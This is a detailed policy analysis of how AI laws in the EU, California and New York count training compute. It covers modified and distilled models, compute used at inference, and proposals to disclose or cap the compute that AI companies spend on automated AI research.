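| Work | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (7) | counts | counts | counts | counts |
| Reinforcement learning (2.5) | probably counts | counts | counts | counts |
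| Synthetic data (1.5) | probably doesn't count | counts | counts | doesn't count |
| Discarded experiments (3) | don't count | don't count | count | don't count |
| Total | probably 9.5 | 11 | 14 | 9.5 |

To reduce paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out of detailed tracking minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. The regulator could still ask for them. If developers also left these operations out of the reported total, a model could reach 12.5 units while its developer reported only 10. Erben and colleagues consider errors of this size acceptable because thresholds are meant to distinguish models that differ by a factor of ten.

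But a small amount of computing can improve a model's abilities. In one stage of post-training for Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, the developers trained the model to prefer better answers. The work that counts under the framework took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original model's training. The model's average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues note that such methods can considerably improve particular abilities, including ones relevant to systemic risk. A compute total would not reflect these improvements, whichever work it included.

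The framework requires one estimate of compute from the model's design and another from the chips, and uses their average. The main text specifies the geometric mean, but the annex specifies the harmonic mean. For estimates of 8.5 and 11.8 units, the geometric mean is just over 10 and the harmonic mean is 9.9, so a regulator would have to choose one.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. One way to update it would be to set it at a tenth of the largest known training run, which would be 4.6 × 10^25 based on Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. The invented model would fall below both figures whichever work was counted, but the same dispute would arise at 10^26 for a project ten times as large.

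## When does a modified or distilled model come under the law?

The counting rules described so far are simplest to apply when one company trains a model from start to finish, but many developers start from somebody else's model. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing website Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos. Fine-tuning usually takes little compute, so a firm can sell a very capable model after doing hardly any computing of its own.

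Training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times as much computation as the EU threshold. If a two-person company fine-tunes it over a weekend, the resulting model stays below every threshold under a law that counts only that company's operations. Under a law that counts all the operations used to train the model, including Meta's, the company becomes responsible for a model above the EU threshold.

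### Europe's one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the firm becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, the Commission treats a change as significant if it takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

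The limit is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more operations. Under the formula of six operations per parameter per token, the number of parameters cancels out when the new training is compared with the original. A firm that continues training a dense model crosses the limit when it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 5.2 trillion tokens, or about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $9 million at Heim and Koessler's price. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large, but it expects more in future.

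One of the example models in the Commission's annex, Model F, has 2.5 billion parameters and took 1.8 × 10^23 operations to train on 12 trillion tokens. A third of that is 6 × 10^22 operations, or 4 trillion tokens. Suppose two firms modify it:

- The first trains it on another 5 trillion tokens of code and scientific papers. This takes 7.5 × 10^22 operations, 42% of the original total, so the firm becomes a provider.
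- The second trains it on 100 billion tokens of legal documents. This takes 1.5 × 10^21 operations, less than 1% of the original total, so the firm does not.

The first firm must document its modification, summarise the new training data and apply a copyright policy to that data, but it doesn't have to do the same for the original training of Model F. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, and the firm must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the systemic risks. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

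It is less clear whether a firm can become a provider with a smaller modification. In its FAQ, the European Commission says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines are more flexible, because they call the one-third figure indicative and require an assessment of each case. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a legal blog post, also describes the test as case-by-case.

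The difference matters because a little training can change a model a lot. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that drastically improved results on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. If a firm used 1% of that compute to make a model much better at virology, the Commission could treat the firm as a provider under the guidelines, but the firm could cite the FAQ in its defence.

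### When nobody knows the original total

If a firm can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the European Commission replaces the usual limit, a third of that compute, with a fixed one. The fixed limit is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) otherwise.

The fixed limits are usually much stricter than a third of the original model's actual training compute, because they assume that the model only just reached the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train. A third of that is 1.5 × 10^26, which is 46 times the fixed limit. For a model without systemic risk that took 9 × 10^24 operations, a third would be 90 times the fixed limit for such models.

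An original developer's secrecy can therefore create duties for its customers. A firm that modifies Model F with 5 × 10^22 operations is below the limit if it knows the original total but above it if it doesn't, so it has a good reason to estimate that total. If the firm has the model's parameters, it needs only the number of training tokens to use the design formula.

### Who has modified the model?

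The one-third rule applies only to a firm that is independent of the original provider. Independence can be hard to determine when a customer supplies data and the provider fine-tunes the model on its own computers. The European Commission suggests looking at who controls the model's weights, which in this case is probably the provider. The modification would then be part of the provider's development of the model, and the customer would not become a provider however much computing it paid for. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary of later guidance from the Commission's AI Office, also mentions control over the resulting system as a factor.

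A firm can become a provider without training anything. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a firm that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU counts as the model's provider. The law can therefore still cover a model whose developer has told customers not to use it in Europe.

### Small changes that add up

The guidelines don't settle whether successive modifications count together. Suppose a firm trains Model F on another 1.5 trillion tokens three times in one year and releases a new version each time. Each modification takes 12.5% of the original compute, so the three together take 37.5%. The firm becomes a provider, with the third release, only if the modifications count together.

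It is also unclear which model counts as the original after the first modification. If it is always the previous version, the limit rises each time. A firm that added 30% to the total in each of three rounds would bring the model to 2.2 times its original compute. The firm would then have used more compute than the original developer, even though no single round exceeded the one-third limit.

Adding up one firm's modifications makes more sense, because the test is about how much the model has changed, and splitting the training into three rounds doesn't necessarily make the change smaller. It is also consistent with how the Commission treats original providers, since it counts all their later development of a model as part of the same model. Pistillo and Villalobos, who propose a lower limit for fine-tuning, would apply it to the total.

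Cases where several firms modify a model in turn are harder. If three firms each add 15% of the original compute, the last one sells a model with 45% more training compute than the original, but it added only a third of the extra compute and may know nothing about the rest. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that providers and licensees deal with shifting responsibility in their contracts. A contract could require each firm to pass on a record of the compute it used, although this wouldn't help with models that anyone can download.

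The rule can also leave a model above 10^25 operations with nobody responsible for its systemic risk. Suppose one firm trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another firm modifies it using 2.4 × 10^24 more. The European Commission counts the operations used to train any existing weights that a new model incorporates, so the total is 1.04 × 10^25. The second firm added only 30% of the original compute, so it isn't a provider under the one-third criterion. The first firm isn't responsible for changes made by an independent firm.

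This can happen whenever the original total is between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25. The pre-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 9.4 × 10^24, is in that range. Below the range, a firm needs to add more than a third of the original total to reach the threshold. The Commission could still decide that a smaller change was significant, but the second firm would have had no clear duty to notify the Commission.

### Fine-tuning and distillation in American laws

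California's SB 53 has no equivalent of the one-third rule. It adds the computing used for a developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications to that used for the original run. This is straightforward if one company does everything, but the law is less clear if another company did the original run.

If the original training run counts, a small company that adds 10^21 operations to an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 has a model above the threshold. Whether the company is a frontier developer then depends on whether fine-tuning a model amounts to training it. If the original run doesn't count, one company could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another could add the same amount, and neither would reach the threshold even though the final model took 1.8 × 10^26.

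SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. As Pistillo and Villalobos explain, the bill "covered" models that had taken more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Fine-tuning one of these created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the result counted as a derivative of the original.

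This threshold is 30% of the original compute for a model just above 10^26, which is close to Europe's one-third threshold, but less than 7% for a model as large as Grok-3. A fixed number is easier to apply because the firm doing the fine-tuning only has to know that the original model was covered, not its exact compute. But fine-tuning apparently didn't count if the original was below 10^26, so a firm could have doubled the training compute of a model at 9 × 10^25 without bringing it under the bill.

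A draft from May 2024 instead covered models trained with enough computing that they could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This might have included a strong distilled model without anyone having to count the teacher's operations. The legislature dropped the wording, which would have required agreement on how to measure performance.

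New York's original RAISE Act applied a $5 million test to distilled models. At Heim and Koessler's price, that sum buys about 7 × 10^24 operations. The 2026 amendments probably removed this test, because they followed California's definitions, which have no separate rule for distilled models. This inference rests on law firms' accounts of the amendments, and only the text of the amended Act can confirm it.

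### Three gaps and their proposed remedies

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend a different remedy for each way of building on an existing model. They wrote before the Commission published its guidelines, and their American proposals were for the executive order, which has since been rescinded. Those proposals could also apply to the state laws, which use the same threshold.

| Technique | Claimed saving in compute | Remedy | Adjusted US threshold | Adjusted EU threshold |
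|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | none given | count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute | still 10^26 | not proposed |
| Distillation and similar reuse | up to about tenfold | regulate the new model if its teacher is above the threshold, or lower the threshold | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% | lower the threshold | 5 × 10^25, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious | 5 × 10^24, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious |

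The 15% limit for fine-tuning comes from a scaling law. Pistillo and Villalobos take a 2% fall in the model's loss as the smallest improvement that is clearly more than random variation. In the scaling law they use, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. A 2% fall therefore requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times as much compute, an increase of 14.4%. By the same formula, Europe's one-third limit corresponds to a fall in loss of about 4%.

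The calculation doesn't show that fine-tuning becomes dangerous at 15%. The scaling law describes training on broad data, while fine-tuning usually concentrates on a few skills. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite Minerva, which became much better at mathematics after fine-tuning with less than 10% of its original compute.

Their limit would also make the total jump. A model with 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training would keep that total if fine-tuning added 14%, but its total would rise to 1.04 × 10^26 if fine-tuning added 16%. One of their examples seems mistaken too. They write that a model of 1.5 × 10^25 operations would fall within the American threshold under this rule, but it would need another 8.5 × 10^25 to reach that threshold.

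For distillation, their tenfold figure is at the high end of the evidence. It relies partly on models such as Orca, which learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and took a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. But a student that needs less compute than its teacher may also be weaker, so it is fairer to compare it with an equally good model trained without a teacher. In one experiment they cite, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than such a model. Adjusting the EU threshold for a 60% saving would lower it to 4 × 10^24, rather than the 10^24 implied by a tenfold saving.

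Two related techniques in reinforcement learning have shown larger savings. In kickstarting, trained systems help a new one learn the same task, and the new one can outperform them. One kickstarted system matched an ordinarily trained one in about a tenth of the steps. Reincarnation, which reuses earlier trained systems to train a new one faster, took 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier system, but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass it.

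Model expansion means copying a small model's trained parameters into a larger model and continuing training from there. This saves compute, so an expanded model can stay under a threshold that an equally capable model trained from scratch would cross. Under Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal, a developer that used expansion would face a lower threshold than one that achieved the same saving with, say, a better training algorithm. They argue that such adjustments are fair because equally capable models should have equal duties, but that reasoning would apply to every improvement in efficiency. A law that adjusted for all of them would need a new threshold for each training method. The European Commission's guidelines have since closed part of the gap by counting the compute used to train the copied parameters, but they don't adjust for the saving.

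### What a distiller can know

A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own computers has the model's parameters and can often estimate the original training compute from them. A distiller may have only the teacher model's answers. The developer of a closed teacher model has probably not published its training compute, and outside estimates can be very uncertain, as they are for GPT-4. A distiller that bought its data set may not know which models produced the answers.

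The first remedy that Pistillo and Villalobos propose for distillation is easier to apply than it looks, because it depends only on whether the teacher is above the threshold. A regulator could publish a list of such models for distillers to check. The list wouldn't include a teacher that a company trains but never releases, a loophole that worries Pistillo and Villalobos. But a company that distils its own secret model has the records for both models, so it can't claim not to know that the teacher is above the threshold. The regulator would still have to find out that the teacher exists.

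Their alternative, a lower threshold for distilled models, requires no information about the teacher model, but the law would have to define distillation. The internet now contains many answers written by chatbots, so if training on any of them made a model distilled, nearly every new model would face the lower threshold. The law would have to set a minimum share of chatbot-written text in the training data, and often only the developer could calculate a model's share.

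The Commission counts the teacher's operations toward the student's total only if they generated private training data, and these are usually few. Suppose a teacher with 200 billion active parameters generates 500 billion tokens of answers. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 2 × 10^23 operations, or 2% of the EU threshold. The student's total would be the same whether training the teacher took 10^25 operations or 10^27.

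### The dispute over Chinese models

Distillation became a political issue in the United States in July 2026. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, described Chinese companies' distillation of American models as "stealing". They were responding to Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The administration was reportedly considering sanctions, but nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability comes from distillation rather than its developers' own work.

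How much this matters for compute thresholds depends on how much computing Moonshot did itself and what it took from American models. According to Transformer, Kratsios said that the company had used Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand. If Moonshot used enough of them, the model is above the EU threshold regardless of distillation. If the model is below the threshold and got much of its ability from American models, its compute total understates what it can do.

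The European Commission counts compute the same way whether or not the teacher's developer agreed to the distillation. This is reasonable for a law about risk, since permission to distil doesn't change how dangerous the resulting model is. The AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based, and the Commission could still designate a capable distilled model below 10^25. California's law doesn't allow this for a model below 10^26, however capable its teacher was.

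## How can computing outside training be counted?

The totals described so far leave out the computing a finished model does when people use it. A trained model can often do better if it uses more computing on each answer, so two products with the same training compute can differ greatly in ability. Companies also use computing for research, and increasingly to run AI systems that do research themselves.

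### More computing for each answer

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes two ways to use more computing to answer a question. In sequential scaling, the model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In parallel scaling, it writes many separate answers, and a program picks the best or the most common one. Extra computing had already helped game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which played far better when it searched ahead than when it relied on its trained network alone.

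In Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' model, each further gain in accuracy takes more compute than the last. Accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. If going from 10^14 to 10^15 operations per answer adds five points, the next five points require 10^16. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also cite research in which more inference compute lowered accuracy.

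Training thresholds do not count any of this computing. According to *Beyond Training*, a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons at length. The figures are illustrative, but a model trained with 10^24 operations is below the thresholds for the heavier duties in every law discussed here.

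### Two operations per parameter per token

Answering users takes about two operations per active parameter per token, the same as generating answers during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 9.8 × 10^10 operations, and a short answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 10^14. If the model instead makes 50 attempts at a problem and writes 20,000 tokens in each, it produces a million tokens and uses about 10^17 operations. This is a thousand times as much computing per answer, with the same training compute.

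Producing 100 trillion tokens takes 9.8 × 10^24 operations, or about 10^25, slightly more than the model's pre-training took. Training takes three times as many operations per token as use does, so total operations in use exceed those in pre-training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it did in pre-training, or about 96 trillion for this model.

The count should include both the tokens the model reads and those it writes, since both pass through the model. A provider can skip some of this work by storing the intermediate results for text that many requests share. Like the training formula, the rule of thumb leaves out attention, so it can be least accurate when a model reasons at great length.

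### Three quantities a law could count

Computing per answer is the number of operations a system uses to respond to one request. It shows how much of the system's performance depends on extra computing at the time of use. Whoever runs the model has the records. That is the developer or its cloud company for a closed model, and potentially anyone for an open one.

A threshold on computing per answer is hard to define because one task can be split into many requests. Suppose a law applied to systems that use more than 10^17 operations per answer. A developer could split a task that takes 3 × 10^17 operations into ten requests of 3 × 10^16 each and stay below the threshold. AI agents, which are programs that let a model work through a long task with tools such as a web browser, already make many requests per task. A customer can also send the same question 50 times and keep the best answer,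 and the provider may not know that the requests belong together.

Total serving compute is the number of operations spent running a model for its users over a stated period. It reflects how widely people use the model but is a poor measure of what it can do. A popular translation tool could use far more serving compute than a specialised model that designs proteins. The count needs a stated period because otherwise any successful model would eventually pass any threshold.

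Ellis-Mohr and colleagues say inference often substantially outweighs training for leading language models, and cite Google's report that inference took 60% of its machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021. They also calculate that producing 137 million answers with BLOOM, an open model, would emit as much carbon as training it. A service that answered a billion questions a day, with the same emissions per answer, would reach that amount in just over three hours.

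The developer of a closed model can add up the compute used to run it from its own records and those of its cloud providers, but nobody has the total for a model that anyone can download. A developer could also keep its reported totals down by giving each update a new name and restarting the count.

Computing by purpose is a developer's total for a period, divided among research, training, serving customers and safety. Of the three quantities, it reveals the most about models the company hasn't released yet. It is also hard to check from outside, because a cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses, but usually only the customer knows what the chips are for. Developers also have more freedom to choose a favourable label with this quantity than with the other two, because one job can serve several purposes. A test of coding ability might appear in a safety report and also help staff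 choose the next training method.

The unit can change the shares as much as the labels do. Suppose a company uses half its chip-hours for training, at 40% utilisation, and half for serving customers, at 10%. Training then accounts for 80% of its operations and serving for 20%. A law that required a minimum share of computing for serving customers would have to specify the unit.

### No threshold attaches a duty to inference

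*Beyond Training*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, describes twenty possible mechanisms for governing models in use, grouped into monitoring, verification and enforcement. It finds that every existing threshold regime bases its duties on training compute, and that none attaches a duty to inference.

Ansari compares only the EU AI Act, the revoked American order and a non-statutory British code, but the finding also fits California, New York, Illinois and South Korea, whose thresholds all count training. The finding needs two small qualifications. The European Commission counts inference that generates private training data. Some duties also concern models in use, such as reporting safety incidents in California, although training compute determines which developers have those duties.

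Ansari judges that commercial technology already exists for fifteen of the twenty mechanisms, though it may not be good enough for a regulator. Ansari also assumes that the company cooperates. None of the mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

Methods for checking training don't transfer easily to inference. A cloud company can check the identity of a customer who books thousands of chips for three months, but inference arrives as a huge number of small requests, many of them written by software. Inspecting those requests intrudes much more on users' privacy than checking a customer's identity.

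### One number for training and inference

Aguirre (2023) called for hard limits on the computation used to train and run neural networks. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* suggests counting the computation for both training and running by tracing back from one of a model's outputs to the computations it depended on.

Adding the operations used for a single answer to those used in training doesn't work, because the answer barely changes the total. If training took 10^25 operations and an answer takes 10^14, the answer adds a hundred-billionth. An answer that took a thousand times more operations would still add only a hundred-millionth.

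A proposal from 2025 would combine the logarithms of training and inference compute instead. Such a score could take the form

S = log10(T) + w × log10(I)

where T is training compute, I is computing per answer, and w is a weight for how much inference matters relative to training. The logarithms suit the pattern that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe, in which each tenfold increase brings a similar gain.

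The table tests the formula on a heavily trained model that answers quickly and a less trained one that takes longer.

| Training compute | Computing per answer | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10^14 | 40 | 33 |
| 10^24 | 10^16 | 40 | 32 |
| 10^24 | 10^17 | 41 | 32.5 |

With a weight of 1, the less trained model matches the other at 10^16 operations per answer and passes it at 10^17. With a weight of 0.5, it stays behind in both cases. A regulator would need evidence to justify a single weight, but Ellis-Mohr and colleagues find that the best way to use inference compute varies with the difficulty of the task and the ability of the model. A weight that suits mathematics could be wrong for writing or biology.

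The formula also needs a fixed value for the computing used per answer, but users can change that amount. A regulator could use the highest setting that the developer offers, but a customer who makes 50 attempts at a question would still add 1.7 to the score when w is 1. If the regulator used total serving compute instead, a model's score would rise as people used it more.

A regulator could calculate this score today but would struggle to defend it as a legal threshold. A more practical rule would require developers to test their models at several levels of inference compute, including very high ones, and to report the compute used with the results. The tests would show directly how much the extra computing helps, so nobody would have to agree on a weight.

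### An early disclosure by purpose

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes three public measures of AI development, including how compute is allocated. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, included a snapshot of its own computing from 13 to 20 July.

News reports agree that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety, but they disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. *אנתרופיק מציגה*, in the Israeli newspaper Globes, says that 12% of the compute for AI-led research went to safety. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, in Bloomberg, is consistent with this, giving a range of 6% to 12% depending on the type of research. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*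 (2026) says that AI-driven work accounted for 12% of all research compute.

If the law capped AI-led research at 15% of research compute, a regulator could tell from EconoTimes' version that the company complied, but not from Globes' version, which gives the share of AI-led research that was about safety and not the amount of AI-led research. Every disclosure should therefore state clearly what each percentage is a percentage of.

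A 2023 promise by OpenAI shows the same problem over a longer period. The company committed 20% of the computing it had secured by then to safety, over several years. Critics later argued that it had promised this to one research team, while OpenAI said it had always meant safety work across the company. The 20% was also based on a fixed amount, while the company kept growing. If its computing tripled each year, 20% of the original amount would be about 2% of the total two years later.

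### California's proposal for automated research

In November 2026, California's government proposed rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more powerful successors. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include transparency about automated research and a power to cap it. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development.

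Under the plan Wiblin describes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing, including the part used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that part if it judged the risk unacceptable. Wiblin supports the plan but warns that the law must define AI research so that companies can't avoid the cap by relabelling their work.

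These are recommendations, and the legislature doesn't return until 7 December. Wiblin notes that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, welcomed several parts of the plan but didn't mention the cap. By default, a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028.

The definition has to specify whether to count only the AI system's own operations or also those of the experiments it starts. Suppose an agent built on a model with 49 billion active parameters processes 100 million tokens while it designs and launches an experiment. The agent uses about 10^19 operations. If the experiment uses 10^22 operations, counting it makes the reported figure about a thousand times larger.

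The law also has to specify how much of the work an AI system must do for that work to count. Ghaffary reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development and collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work. These are shares of work, not computing, but a disclosure covering AI-assisted research would include far more than one covering only AI-led research.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, argues for narrow laws that keep humans in control of AI development. It warns against treating every use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, since the field has long used AI this way. A definition that covers only research directed by AI systems with little human oversight would meet that concern, but applying it would require knowing how closely people supervise the work, which chip records don't show.

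Figures for each use of computing over time would also help outsiders to judge how far AI, rather than spending on computing, is speeding up AI companies' progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate, while sceptics pointed to the company's even faster growth in spending on computing.

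### Caps and reserved shares

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed requiring companies to devote minimum shares of their computing to certain uses, instead of capping research directly. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% to make its models more capable.

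Like Erben and colleagues, the AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate safety work from capability work. It would therefore require companies to publish the results of work done with the safety share, and the code with some exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its products would then be giving the improvements to its competitors. The drawback is that researchers may avoid using their company's best methods in work they have to publish. The proposal would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it.

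The term "outside customer" also needs a definition. Another firm could rent a company's model, use it to generate training data and sell the data back to the company. The computing would count as serving a customer even though it helped to train the next model. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a cap based on audited disclosures. Companies would log the chip-hours of every job, convert hours on different chips to a common unit, and classify the jobs by purpose. The log would also link each agent to the research jobs it started, so a regulator could count those jobs separately from the agent's own computing.

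One proposal counts computing used for any work that makes models more capable, even if the work also makes them safer. In its invented example, a company uses 64% of its computing for capability research and another 2% to serve customers in a way that produces data for further training, so 66% counts. The proposal acknowledges that no sharp definition exists. To check the labels, companies would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that they had classified as other work.

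This broad rule makes relabelling harder, because an auditor needs to find only one effect on capabilities. But much safety research would then have to compete with ordinary product development for the computing allowed under the cap.

In a companion post, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an AI-driven surge in progress by a year. A cap set as a share of a company's computing allows more computing as the company grows. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a company's computing also quadrupled in a year, 15% of the new total would equal 60% of the old one, nearly as much as the 64% in Dean and Larsen's example before the cap.

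The law would also have to specify whether idle chips count toward the total. Under a 15% cap, a company with 100,000 equal chips could use 15,000 for research. If it installs another 20,000 and leaves them switched off, its allowance rises to 18,000 unless the law excludes idle chips.

IFP, an American think tank, proposes limits only if automated research passes a threshold for severe risk. The government would then encourage companies to shift resources to serving customers, building applications or making the research safer. This avoids restricting harmless automation, but officials would have to decide in advance which activities are risky and how much of each is too much.

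The proposals also differ on who should give up computing for safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. In Gan's economic model, moving computing from customers to safety early lowers the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a lower assumption. Cutting capability research as well lowers it by less than one more percentage point. These results depend on assumptions about how much safety research achieves, but they show why a safety minimum is incomplete unless it also covers where the computing comes from. The AI Futures Project's 70% share for customers would limit how much computing safety research could take from them, although Gan finds that source nearly sufficient.

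### The speed of a cluster

A law can count how much computing a group of machines could do, which avoids having to classify the work they actually do. The revoked American order did this by setting a reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second. No AI law now in force or due to take effect has a similar test.

A cluster of that size takes about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or 29 days at a more realistic 40% utilisation. At 40%, it would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 in about three days.

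A cluster's owner knows how many chips it has before training starts, and can report the number without revealing anything about the owner's models. But the cluster's maximum speed also depends on numerical precision. A cluster of 60,000 H100s can reach about 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits, which is below the order's threshold, and 1.2 × 10^20 at 8 bits, which is above it. The order's phrase "theoretical maximum" favours the higher figure, but a new law should specify the precision.

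Capacity can also be used to estimate inference. At 10% utilisation, a cluster at the threshold could run the model with 49 billion active parameters at about 100 million tokens per second. If each agent processed 50 tokens per second, the cluster could serve two million agents at once. By comparison, Ghaffary reports that Anthropic had just over 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026.

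Capacity limits what the owner can plausibly report, though it doesn't show what the owner uses the machines for. Over a 90-day quarter, the cluster could perform at most 7.8 × 10^26 operations. If the company reported 2 × 10^26 for training and 10^26 for serving customers, its average utilisation would be 39%, which is believable. If it reported a tenth of those amounts, a regulator would have good reason to ask what the chips had been doing the rest of the time.

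## What must developers report, and what follows if the figure is wrong?

In the EU, a company that plans to exceed 10^25 operations must give the European Commission a figure, often before training starts. Under California's SB 53, a developer calculates its own total and decides whether the law covers it, but doesn't have to report the total or show anyone the calculation.

### The figure before training

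Suppose a company plans a language model with 100 billion active parameters. Pre-training on 18 trillion tokens will take about 1.08 × 10^25 operations, and the company expects post-training to take another 1.2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25.

The European Commission expects providers to make this estimate before the large pre-training run begins, because a company has to reserve its computing in advance, according to *Recital 112*, Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant passage of the AI Act. The two-week period for notifying the Commission therefore starts with the estimate. Pre-training this model on 10,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation would take about 32 days, so the notification would be due before the model was finished even if training began on the day of the estimate.

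The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and describe how the company estimated it, including any approximations. The Commission also expects the company to document its uncertainty, but doesn't list that in the notification's contents. If a company reported 1.2 × 10^25, for example, then unless officials asked, they might not learn that it considered anything from 9 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 possible.

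According to *Article 52* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a provider must notify when its model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a) of having high-impact capabilities. Compute above 10^25 only creates a presumption that the model has them. A provider that believes its model lacks these capabilities could use this wording to argue that the model never met the condition and that it had nothing to notify. The argument would probably fail, because recital 112 ties notification to the requirements that lead to the presumption, and because under the Act, providers are to put their objections in the notification.

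A provider whose estimate is below the threshold doesn't have to notify, but under the guidelines it should keep monitoring its compute for as long as it develops the model.

### Contesting the presumption

A provider that wants to rebut the presumption must submit its arguments with the notification, when there may not yet be a model to test. The European Commission therefore accepts forecasts, such as benchmark results predicted from smaller models, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the number of parameters and the training techniques.

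The arguments have to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The Commission will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, which helps the company in the example, whose total is only 20% over. Planned safeguards don't help, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which its provider has to keep managing.

If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends a draft decision and lets the provider respond. The heavier duties continue until the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the arguments. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for example if it predicted weak test results and then got strong ones.

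Under Article 52, providers of models that the Commission designates itself can ask for a reassessment after six months, and every six months after that, if they have new reasons. The article has no matching procedure for models classified through the compute presumption. The omission is odd, because a model that was among the most advanced in 2025 may be ordinary by 2027.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a legal note on the start of enforcement, mentions no provider that has contested its classification, though a provider could do so without the public noticing. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it may protect trade secrets. A model may be missing from the list because it is below the threshold, because its provider has rebutted the presumption, or because the Commission is keeping its name confidential.

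### The figure in the files

The Act also requires technical documentation for general-purpose models trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the training time and the computational resources used for training, such as the number of floating-point operations.

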